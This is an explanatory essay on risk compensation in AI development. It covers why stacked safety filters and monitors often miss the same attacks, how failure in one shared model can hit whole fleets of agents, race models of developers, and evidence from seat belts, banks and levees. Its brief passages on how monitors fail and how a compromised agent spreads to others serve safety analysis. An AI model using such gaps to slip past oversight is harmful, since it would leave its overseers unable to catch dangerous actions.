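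Alarming test results deserve more weight than reassuring ones, because a single failure proves that the failure is possible, while a clean run only limits how common failures are likely to be. Tests are therefore better at justifying more caution than less. A developer that loses money with each week of delay will be tempted to give reassuring results more weight.

The remedies that Guest and colleagues propose fit this problem fairly well. Outside auditors have less reason than developers to find a system safe. Researchers can say whether they expect a technique to work on stronger models. Developers can keep control of their models after release, for example by running them on their own servers, so that they can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 in June, but a company that had let customers download the model could not have recalled the copies.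 Withdrawing a model limits the harm from overconfidence but does not undo harm that has already happened.

### Why stacked safeguards disappoint

Developers often argue that no single safeguard has to be perfect because they use several in a row. How much the extra safeguards help depends on how often they miss the same attacks. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 0.01%. But if half of the attacks that get past the first filter also get past the second, together they miss 0.5%, which is fifty times as many and half of what one filter misses alone.

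A second filter's value depends on how well it catches the attacks that the first one missed. If each filter misses 1% of attacks when tested alone, and the second misses just 5% of those that the first missed, the two together miss 0.05% of all attacks, five times the figure for independent filters. Filters are likely to miss the same attacks if the same team built them, trained them on the same examples, or based them on the same model. A third filter of the same kind would help less than its own test score suggests. If the second and third filters each missed half of the attacks that reached them, the three together would miss 0.25% of attacks, instead of the one in a million that independence would imply.

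Testing each filter separately cannot reveal the overlap. To measure it, a developer has to collect attacks that beat the first filter and try them on the second. With 200 such attacks, it could easily tell an overlap of 1% from one of 50%. Without that experiment, it has no good basis for multiplying the two miss rates. If it multiplies them anyway, it may believe it has reduced risk fifty times as much as it has.

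The political scientist Scott Sagan showed that extra layers of protection can add less safety than an organisation expects, and can even make it less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he asked whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure, and gave three reasons they might not. The first is common-cause failure, in which an extra part introduces a failure that defeats the whole system. Each additional guard, for example, is another person who might help a thief from inside. The second is social shirking, in which guards may pay less attention because they know others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, his name for risk compensation in response to a backup.

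Sagan's account of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, includes both a common cause and overcompensation. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in the booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. Engineers warned before the launch that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. Officials, reassured by the backup, launched in unusually cold conditions, and the cold disabled both rings.

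Shirking will often waste part of a safeguard without making it harmful. Suppose a human reviewer misses 10% of an AI agent's harmful actions, and the firm adds a monitor that also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, only 1% should get through. If the reviewer relaxes and misses half of what the monitor lets past, 5% get through, still fewer than before. If he stops checking altogether, 10% get through, as before. The combination is worse than the reviewer alone only if the monitor is less reliable than he was and he gives up most of his own checking.

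### One cause, thousands of deployments

Common risk can come from overlap between deployments as well as between safeguards. Similarly, banks that insure one another are still exposed to risks they all share. Suppose 1,000 deployments of an agent each have a 0.8% yearly chance of failing independently, and there is a 0.2% yearly chance that a flaw in the shared model makes all of them fail together. The expected number of failures is about 8 + 2 = 10 a year. A new tool then removes 90% of the independent failures and none of the common ones, and use grows fivefold in response.

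| | Before the tool | With the tool, same use | With the tool, fivefold use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected independent failures a year | 8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Expected common failures a year | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Expected failures in total | 10 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Deployments that fail in a common event | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Expected failures rise from 10 to 14 a year, and the rare disaster is five times as large. Almost nobody would notice, because the common event comes about once in 500 years. In a typical year, the developer would see failures fall from 8 to 4 while its business grew fivefold. It would have a 98% chance of going ten years without seeing the common event. From that record, it would estimate the break-even expansion at tenfold, when it is really about 3.6-fold.

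If a tool removes a fraction b of the independent harm and common harm makes up a share c of the total, the break-even expansion is

1/(1 − b(1 − c)).

Suppose a safety tool prevents 90% of the harm from ordinary failures but none of the harm from common failures, which strike many systems together. If common failures cause 2% of the harm without the tool, deployment can grow about 8.5-fold before total expected harm exceeds its original level. That limit falls to 3.6-fold if they cause 20% of the harm, and to only 1.8-fold if they cause half. A tool that prevented 90% of both kinds of harm would allow tenfold growth. In the 20% case, if 10 failures were expected originally, fivefold growth would lead to 14 expected failures with the first tool and 5 with the second.

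The developer could instead spread the 5,000 deployments over five models with unrelated flaws. The expected number of failures would stay at 14. A common event would happen about once a century instead of once in 500 years, but it would hit 1,000 deployments instead of 5,000. That is an improvement if 5,000 failures at once do more than five times the harm of 1,000, as they probably would if the same few engineers had to repair them all.

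The benefit depends on the flaws being unrelated. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* distinguishes failures of one widely used model from failures that several models have in common because they share training data or a similar design. Buying models from five suppliers may therefore give a firm less variety than it expects.

Failures can also share a cause outside the model. All four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment happened in evaluations built by the same partner, with the same mistaken connection to the internet. Fixing that one set-up would probably have prevented all four.

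### What follows for fleets built on one model

Nagaraj and Lee turn this kind of example into a general result. They write the harm from agent k as

L = aJ + ξ,

where J is a shock that reaches the whole fleet, a is how strongly the agent responds to it, and ξ is the agent's own independent harm. In the simplest case, the shock has size M and happens with probability p. As the fleet grows, the independent harms average out to their mean, μ. The shock does not average out, because it reaches all the agents together.

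To capture bad outcomes, they use expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst share s of cases. For a very large fleet with an average response of one, and a p no larger than s, it approaches

Mp/s + μ.

The example above fits this formula. Let M be the failure of the whole fleet, p be 0.2%, and s be the worst 1% of years. The tool cuts the overall average failure rate from 1% to 0.28%, but in those worst years it cuts the average share of a large fleet that fails only from 20.8% to 20.1%. The formula does not include fleet size, so if the fleet grows fivefold, the same share fails and the number of failures also grows fivefold.

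For irreversible harm, the part of this figure that comes from the common shock is proportional to g(1 − c), where g is now the share of the fleet exposed to the shock and c is the strength of prevention. Stopping half of the dangerous actions beforehand reduces this risk as much as halving the exposed share, and doing both leaves a quarter of it. Detection does not appear in the formula, largely because of an assumption that it comes only after the irreversible action. That is true of a monitor that reviews a log overnight, but not of a classifier that blocks a payment before it leaves the bank. Such a classifier counts here as prevention, but if the whole fleet relies on a single classifier, a flaw in it can become the next common shock.

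Failures can also spread from one agent to another. Suppose each agent is linked to an average of 10 others, and a compromised agent has a 20% chance of infecting each of them. Each infection causes two more on average, and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet. If the chance falls to 9%, each infection causes fewer than one more on average, and outbreaks die out. Using different models can reduce the chance of infection, because an attack on one may not work on another. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20% of the fleet, but an attacker who could start one in every group would still reach about 80%.

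Using different models does not fully protect a fleet, because agents increasingly read one another's output. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that each agent adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm to its own. This multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ), so the harm doubles when λ is one half. In a large fleet without a common shock, a constant λ makes harm greater but no less predictable.

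The result changes if agents rely on one another more under stress. If λ rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.8 in a crisis, average harm across the fleet rises from 1.25 to 5 times its original level, even if no two agents share a model. Splitting the agents into groups that interact only internally reduces this danger, as long as the groups do not all come under stress at once.

Wider use may also make a common failure more likely. An attacker who finds a flaw in a shared model can use it against every deployment, so the reward grows with the number of deployments, while the effort needed to find the flaw may stay the same. In the worked example, the 0.2% chance of a common failure might then rise as use grew fivefold, and expected failures would exceed 14. If that chance doubled, they would reach 24.

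Nagaraj and Lee describe their work as preliminary and their numbers as illustrative, and they call estimating these quantities from real deployments the central open problem. The mathematics is therefore more secure than any particular figure for AI. A developer can count its ordinary failures every week, but the break-even expansion depends heavily on how much of the harm comes from failures that strike together, and years without any such failures provide little evidence about that share.

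## How competition changes the response to safer technology

A developer without rivals loses only time by waiting for better safety work, but one in a race may also lose to a competitor. The racing developer therefore has more reason to respond to a safety advance by taking more risk. Researchers disagree on whether competition makes this risk compensation stronger, mainly because their models differ on how much more risk rivals could still take.

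### Two rivals and a choice of versions

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be first to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or use any version of the technology up to its own level. A state at level 2 can use the level-2 version, which it barely understands, or the level-1 version, which is safer but less likely to win. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and runs no risk of disaster.

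Each side counts a disaster as a loss of 1 and losing the race as a loss of e, which is between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call e the enmity between the rivals. If e is 0.3, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster.

A safety advance lowers the chance that a state causes a disaster when it uses the most powerful version available to it. If neither state changes its behaviour, total risk falls. But the advance may lead a state that was waiting, or using a weaker version, to choose the most powerful one, which gives its rival more reason to do the same.

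The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster when one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The figures follow from the model's rules and the values in its main example. Where more than one outcome is stable, the table uses the least risky, as Stafford and colleagues do.

| Disaster risk per use of the most powerful version | Total risk, mild rivalry (e = 0.3) | Total risk, hostile rivalry (e = 0.6) |
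|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

When rivalry is mild and the risk is 25%, both states wait at first, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. At 18%, the leader uses the weaker version immediately, and both states would use the most powerful version if the laggard caught up. At 16%, both use their most powerful versions from the start. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 25% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more than four times as likely.

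Beyond that point, neither state has a more reckless option, so every further advance reduces total risk. But even at 6%, total risk is higher than when the technology was too dangerous for either side to use at full power.

Under hostile rivalry, both states already use their most powerful versions when the danger level is 25%, so the same advance to 16% cuts total risk from 26.7% to 17.1%. Safety work can still raise total risk between hostile rivals, but only when the technology starts out more dangerous, as in the step from 40% to 25%. In every row of the table, total risk is at least as high with hostile rivals as with mild ones.

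Stafford and colleagues marked their draft paper as preliminary. They proved that total risk rises and then falls when the two states are evenly matched, and they found the same pattern numerically when one is behind. The pattern also appeared with more than two rivals and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

One suggestion is that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they are good enough to make powerful weapons much safer. Major military powers, for example, have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of mistakes, and a partial advance might persuade them to go ahead too early. Researchers could also work first on making a less powerful version safe, so that states choose it over a riskier one. But withholding results would do harm if rival states were already using their most powerful versions, and outsiders may not know whether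 they are.

### Companies at the limit of performance

Robert Trager and four colleagues built a related model of the safety-performance tradeoff, which also applies to companies. Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned the model into an interactive web tool, describes the tradeoff as a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough lets companies keep the same performance at less risk, but competing companies may instead choose riskier systems with higher performance, which can cancel the whole benefit. Once companies reach the performance boundary, where further performance costs too much, they stop making this trade and safety improvements reduce risk.

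In a small example, two companies choose capabilities C₁ and C₂, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined capability. As in Trammell's single-developer model, the probability of avoiding a disaster is exp(−(C₁ + C₂)/S), where S is safety work. If there is no disaster, the winner gets k + 1 and the loser gets k. If there is one, both get nothing.

If both companies weigh survival against payoff as Trammell's developer does, each chooses

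C = S/(2 + 4k).

Doubling S doubles both companies' capabilities, so the probability of survival stays at exp(−1/(1 + 2k)) regardless of how much safety work is done. The table assumes that neither company can raise C above 2. It compares cautious companies, for which losing is much better than a disaster (k = 0.5), with reckless companies, for which losing is as bad as a disaster (k = 0).

| Safety work (S) | Cautious companies: C | Survival | Reckless companies: C | Survival |
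|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 1 | 61% | 2 | 37% |
| 8 | 2 | 61% | 2 | 61% |
| 16 | 2 | 78% | 2 | 78% |

Doubling safety work from 4 to 8 doesn't make the cautious companies any safer, because they double their capabilities in response. The reckless companies have already reached the capability limit, so their chance of survival rises from 37% to 61%. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes from the larger model that safety improvements may be most useful where companies are not safety-conscious, and that small improvements may encourage cautious companies to take more risk.

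In this example, the extra safety work is sometimes wasted but never makes a disaster more likely. Modeling Cooperation considers a net rise in risk an edge case that is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". A net rise would require both an advance that makes systems safer at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. Net rises are easier to produce in Stafford and colleagues' model, partly because states choose between a few distinct versions, so a small advance can lead both states to switch from waiting to using the most powerful one.

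A safety improvement may also move the performance boundary by helping researchers develop more powerful technology. In that case, even companies at the boundary will compensate to some extent. A monitor that made it practical to leave an agent working for days might have this effect.

### Whether rivalry makes compensation worse

Trammell suspects that compensation is worse in races. This is compatible with the finding that safety advances are more likely to reduce risk when rivals are hostile. In the two-company example, a company with no rival would win with even the smallest capability, so it would take almost no risk, and extra safety work would give it no reason to take more. Adding a rival creates the compensation. Making the rivals more hostile pushes them to the limit sooner, and they stop compensating once they reach it.

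Whether rivalry strengthens or weakens compensation therefore depends on how close developers already are to training and deploying as much as they can, which may differ between the two activities. Better safety tools could speed up Anthropic's training only a little, since its delay is six weeks, but better filters could widen its deployment more, since it has paused public releases.

The result for hostile rivals also depends on the assumption in Stafford and colleagues' model that states can't speed up their research by trying harder. If they could, hostile rivals that already used their most powerful versions could still respond to a safety advance by developing more powerful ones sooner.

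In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance their capabilities. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leader is above the threshold, and neither does otherwise. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

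In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is constant. If this hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Pacing means that firms that start level at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold does. Between these values, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Safety progress can start a race by lowering the hazard or end one by raising g. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A safety tool that cuts the hazard above the threshold from 1.2 to 0.45 switches firms from pacing to racing, and their chance of disaster in each unit of time rises from zero to 36%. If safety research then raises g to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the race ends because the hazard of 0.45 is now above both.

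Faster safety progress favours restraint because the capability level at which systems become dangerous rises almost as fast as a firm can advance, so the firm gains less by exceeding it. Firms that stay below that level still use all the extra safety to build more capable systems, but they take no risk. As in Carlsmith's toy model, this requires them to know where the danger begins.

Pacing also requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the hazard is in the middle range, pacing can fail if firms can hide new models for long enough before deploying them. A firm can then build a large lead before its rival responds. They suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could reduce this problem. An evaluation that reveals a rival's progress can therefore support restraint, even if it doesn't make any model safer.

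*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the size of the catastrophe does not deter rivals from deploying, because the catastrophe appears in every rival's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. If this is right, making the catastrophe less severe would not lead rivals to compensate by deploying sooner. By contrast, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model respond to danger, because a leader can reduce the risk it faces by slowing down.

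### More firms and faster development

The number of rivals matters as well as their hostility. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

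Above a certain market size, firms race to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise earns the winner 100 and the others nothing. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 20. But if other firms will build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 60, while one that joins with a one-in-three chance of winning expects to lose about 47.

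This firm is far from cautious enough to hold AGI back, so a modest fall in the risk of doom would not change its decision to race, though it could change how the firm divides its resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the same critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources may improve safety when there are fewer firms, because each can spend more on both safety and speed.

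*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that whether extra resources help depends instead on how much harder higher performance makes safety to achieve. In its model, identical firms buy computing power for both safety and performance. For example, safety and performance might each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If a 1% rise in performance then makes safety 1.5% harder to achieve, doubling both kinds of spending lowers a firm's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%. If it makes safety only 0.5% harder, the odds rise by about 19%. Cheaper computing can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

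Subsidizing only the more careful developer can reduce safety. In the model, small subsidies often did so when that firm was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival, although a large enough subsidy to a single firm let it win and still spend heavily on safety. A safety tool that saves computing power could have similar effects if the developer uses the savings for both safety and performance.

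Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory. The effect of a small lead may matter more than the number of rivals. Ten companies that can all profit from AI have less reason to take risks than two that expect the winner to take everything.

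*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the effects of safety work and speed in a model of three competing laboratories, each of which uses half of its computing power for capabilities research and 5% for safety. At full speed, very fast progress lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, as in Gan's earlier scenario. If every laboratory had to use 25% for safety, the probability would fall to 53.6%. If all three instead followed a common limit on capabilities research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the probability would be 4.1%.

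These figures are only illustrative, but they show that safety work can help in a race, though far less than if the laboratories slowed down together. In Gan's model, each laboratory also races harder when there are more of them. If one slows down alone, the others slow down too, but by less. UChicago Harris similarly reports that rivals should slow down in response to a convincing promise of restraint, but neither model suggests that one cautious company can end a race alone.

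### An experiment with risk and rivalry

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online and asked each to play a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, which the players split if they tied.

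Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback. Only players who won or tied could have a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds faced half of the maximum.

The stakes differed greatly between the groups. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn an average of about 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%.

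Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

The opponent's last move mattered much more. In the main analysis of 338 participants, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The release rules that refer to rivals suggest that companies may respond to one another in a similar way.

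The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safely, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent were, if anything, more likely to repeat it when they were ahead. The experiment gives some inconclusive support to Stafford and colleagues' argument that a hostile state that is behind but still has a fair chance may gamble on technology it barely understands.

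The results also give limited support to the claim that lower risk invites recklessness. Reducing the maximum risk from 90% to 60% did not make people more reckless. In the group with a maximum of 10%, the test statistics, the regression estimates and the paper's own model all point to a small to moderate increase in Unsafe choices, although one caption in the paper states that this group chose Unsafe less often. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group months after registering their plan, partly because of what they had seen in the first two groups, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned from the start.

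Lowering the maximum setback risk from 60% to 10% made the average player safer, even if it also led players to choose Unsafe more often. With a 10% maximum, a player's risk could not exceed 10% even if they chose Unsafe every round. With a 60% maximum, it exceeded 10% if they chose Unsafe in more than a sixth of the rounds, and Unsafe choices were common in every group.

Each participant faced one maximum risk throughout the game, so the experiment compared people under different risks and did not test how people respond when a safety tool lowers their risk partway through. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition strengthens the response to lower risk. That would require a version in which some people play alone.

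Companies differ from these players in ways that could strengthen or weaken the result. A company has years to learn from its rivals, and its board, customers and regulators may restrain it, but it also competes for far larger prizes. Developers have to estimate their risk, which the players knew exactly. An AI disaster could also harm rivals and the public, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk.

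## What happened when cars, banks, floodplains and aircraft became safer

Decades of evidence from cars, banks, floodplains and aircraft bear on how people respond when an activity becomes safer. They can take more risk each time, like a driver who speeds up, or do the activity more often, like a driver who makes more trips. Deploying AI more widely is closer to the second response, but most studies of cars measure only the first.

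### Seat belts and Peltzman's claim

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, concluded that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He used accident records from 1947 to 1972 to project how many people would have died without the rules, then compared this with the actual number. The rules seemed not to have reduced total road deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, and more accidents damaged property.

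The claim of full offset depends on Peltzman's projection. If anything missing from his model made roads more dangerous after the rules took effect, he would have mistaken its effect for reckless driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and accounted for factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. Vrolix (2006), in the review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, reports that Crandall and Graham found extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

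Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978. It linked the standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths and also to somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman found.

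The economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, points out on Econlib that the theory predicts only a partial offset. When the price of something falls, people buy more of it, but they don't necessarily spend more on it in total. Henderson also argues that faster driving is a benefit because it saves time. Peltzman had asked whether the rules achieved their goal of reducing deaths, not whether people were better off.

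Seat belt laws allow a better test because American states adopted them at different times. A belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if pedestrian deaths rise after a law, worse driving is a likely cause. Vrolix describes two studies that found such a rise. Harvey and Durbin found that after Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists, though they did not rule out other causes. Evans and Graham studied all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that the laws reduced deaths in cars by about 8%. In states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

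Even these results imply only a partial offset. In this period, about 35,000 people a year died inside cars in the United States, and about 5,000 died outside them. An 8% fall in deaths inside cars saves about 2,800 lives a year. If all deaths outside cars had risen by 14.3%, the largest of these increases, that would have added about 715 deaths a year.

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, questioned whether riskier driving offset any of the benefit of seat belts. People may wear belts more where driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful in the raw data. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using data from every state from 1983 to 1997 to isolate the changes in belt use that the laws produced. Belt use significantly reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them.

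However, they estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the 5,536 the government expected. The government's figure is close to what the laboratory evidence implies. If a belt prevents 45% of deaths, the rise in use should reduce deaths in cars by about 14%, or 5,000 a year. Reckless driving could explain part of the shortfall, but it should also have increased pedestrian deaths. People who started wearing belts because of the laws may instead have worn them mainly on short trips or where police could see them.

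Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a car just because someone was unbelted reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. Weaker laws had smaller and less certain effects. The main results again showed no change in deaths outside cars. But when they gave more weight to populous states, three of four estimates linked a switch from a weak law to a strong one with more deaths outside cars, so some compensation is still possible, at least in the more populous states.

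Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied individual drivers instead of state totals. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, about 270 of whom switched to a car with airbags and a similar number to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have these devices, so simply comparing drivers with and without them would have overstated their benefit. After adjusting for this, Winston and colleagues found that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips.

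That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The original sample contained 614 accidents with only property damage, 16 with possible injuries and 16 with evident injuries or worse. Engineers had estimated that airbags would reduce the chance of injury by 20%. Even if every car had an airbag, that would have meant only about three fewer of those last 16 accidents, and a study this small could easily have missed the full benefit. Airbags also don't prevent collisions, so we would expect an unchanged collision rate if people drove as before. The result for antilock brakes is stronger evidence, because laboratory tests suggested that they should prevent collisions, though some drivers may not have used them properly.

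### Racing drivers, insured drivers and warning systems

Motor racing provides clearer evidence of risk compensation. In the American stock-car series NASCAR, the same drivers race on the same tracks under rules that dictate their safety equipment. Russell Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that this removes most of the differences in roads, laws and weather that complicate studies of ordinary traffic. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), the study's data covered 1972 to 1993, and a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving.

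If a 10% safer car means a 10% lower chance of injury in each accident, and accidents rise by 2%, injuries still fall by about 8%. That is an elasticity of about 0.2, far below the value of one at which total harm stops falling. Formula One drivers responded much more strongly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that their response fully offset the safety changes between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

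A measure that protects the person taking the risk may also shift harm to others. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that NASCAR's head-and-neck restraint requirement almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but there were more accidents per race, and the risk to spectators and pit crews rose. Counting only driver injuries would have made the restraint look like a complete success. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting only harms to its customers.

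Insurance seems to increase risk-taking more reliably than protective equipment does. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) used state data from 1970 to 1998 and found that car insurance led to more traffic deaths. This is moral hazard, not risk compensation, and the contrast with the seat belt results is one reason not to assume that AI safety tools will affect developers the way insurance affects banks.

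Recent driver-assistance systems are more like AI monitors, because they watch for danger and sound an alarm. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched every speeding ticket issued to private cars in Israel in 2018 with records of 2.6 million cars, grouped into 6,318 models. Models that warned of lane departures, short following distances or pedestrians had about 11 to 14% more speeding tickets, after allowing for the number of cars and how far people drove them. But the difference appeared only in models whose drivers also collected many parking tickets, so the average may be a poor guide to how the people most likely to cause harm respond. The study also can't show that the systems caused the speeding, because people who like to drive fast may choose newer, better-equipped models.

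Vertlib and colleagues also mention one of the few findings about increased use. Older drivers who got driver-assistance systems that included collision warnings drove for many more hours and over longer distances than before. If a system halved such a driver's risk per kilometre and she drove twice as far, a study of crashes per kilometre would show that her risk had halved, although her total risk had not changed.

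### Banks that could pass on their risks

Banks provide the most direct test of whether hedging leads firms to borrow more. In *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Lending at Banks*, Cebenoyan and Strahan compared American banks that both bought and sold business loans with banks that did not. A bank that only sells loans may just want fewer of them, but one that also buys them is probably spreading its risks. The banks that did both held less capital than the others, meaning they were more leveraged, and put a larger share of their assets into risky business loans.

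The banks both kept thinner buffers and made more of the loans that the buffers were meant to cover. When Cebenoyan and Strahan compared banks with similar leverage and lending, those that traded loans were less risky. They concluded that better risk management would probably make credit more available but would not make banks safer. The comparison can't fully rule out that banks that already wanted to lend aggressively took up loan trading to help them do it.

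Wagner and Nijskens, in *Credit risk transfer activities and systemic risk*, looked at how such trading affected the system as a whole before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. They studied banks that began to use credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, or collateralised loan obligations, which are bundles of loans cut into slices and sold to investors. After a bank first used either one, its share price became more sensitive to movements in the market. The measure of this sensitivity is called beta, and it depends on two things:

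beta = correlation with the market × (the bank's volatility ÷ the market's volatility).

The increase in beta came entirely from the banks' correlation with the market. For example, if a bank's shares are 1.5 times as volatile as the market and their correlation with it rises from 0.4 to 0.6, beta rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though the shares are no more volatile. Banks that passed on their own borrowers' risks and took on risks that many others shared could look no riskier individually while becoming more likely to get into trouble together. The evidence comes from share prices, not failures, so it mainly shows that investors saw the banks becoming more alike.

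A bank can also misjudge how much risk it has passed on. *Credit Risk Transfer and Bank Insolvency Risk* shows in theory that a bank can become more likely to fail if it sells the safest slice of its loans and keeps the slice that takes the first losses. This can happen even if the bank doesn't borrow more or take new risks, so a rise in failures after such sales isn't necessarily evidence of risk compensation.

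Calm markets can have a similar effect to hedging. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) studied about two centuries of data from 60 countries. Long periods of unusually low volatility in share prices tended to precede rapid growth in credit and then banking crises. This fits the volatility paradox, though the calm had many causes besides better safety measures.

*Systemic risk and individual risk* finds that when individual banks are sounder, the banking system is more resilient to shocks. Individual banks' risks are an important part of the system's risk, though they do not add up to it. Much may depend on how a bank becomes sounder. Holding more capital protects it better against any loss, including losses that other banks share, while trading away its own borrowers' risks protects it mainly against losses that other banks do not share.

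### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that protects the land behind it from ordinary river floods, but a flood that breaks or overtops it can hit everyone there at once. If people build more on that land because it seems safe, the total loss can rise even though each house floods less often.

Suppose property worth $100 million stands on a floodplain, and a flood destroys a fifth of it once every ten years on average, an average loss of $2 million a year. A levee then reduces floods to one every hundred years on average, but when it breaks, the water is deep and fast and destroys half of the property. If the amount of property stays the same, the expected loss falls to $0.5 million a year. Although floods are now ten times rarer, the expected loss returns to $2 million a year if the property grows only fourfold, to $400 million. A single flood then destroys $200 million of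 property, compared with $20 million before the levee.

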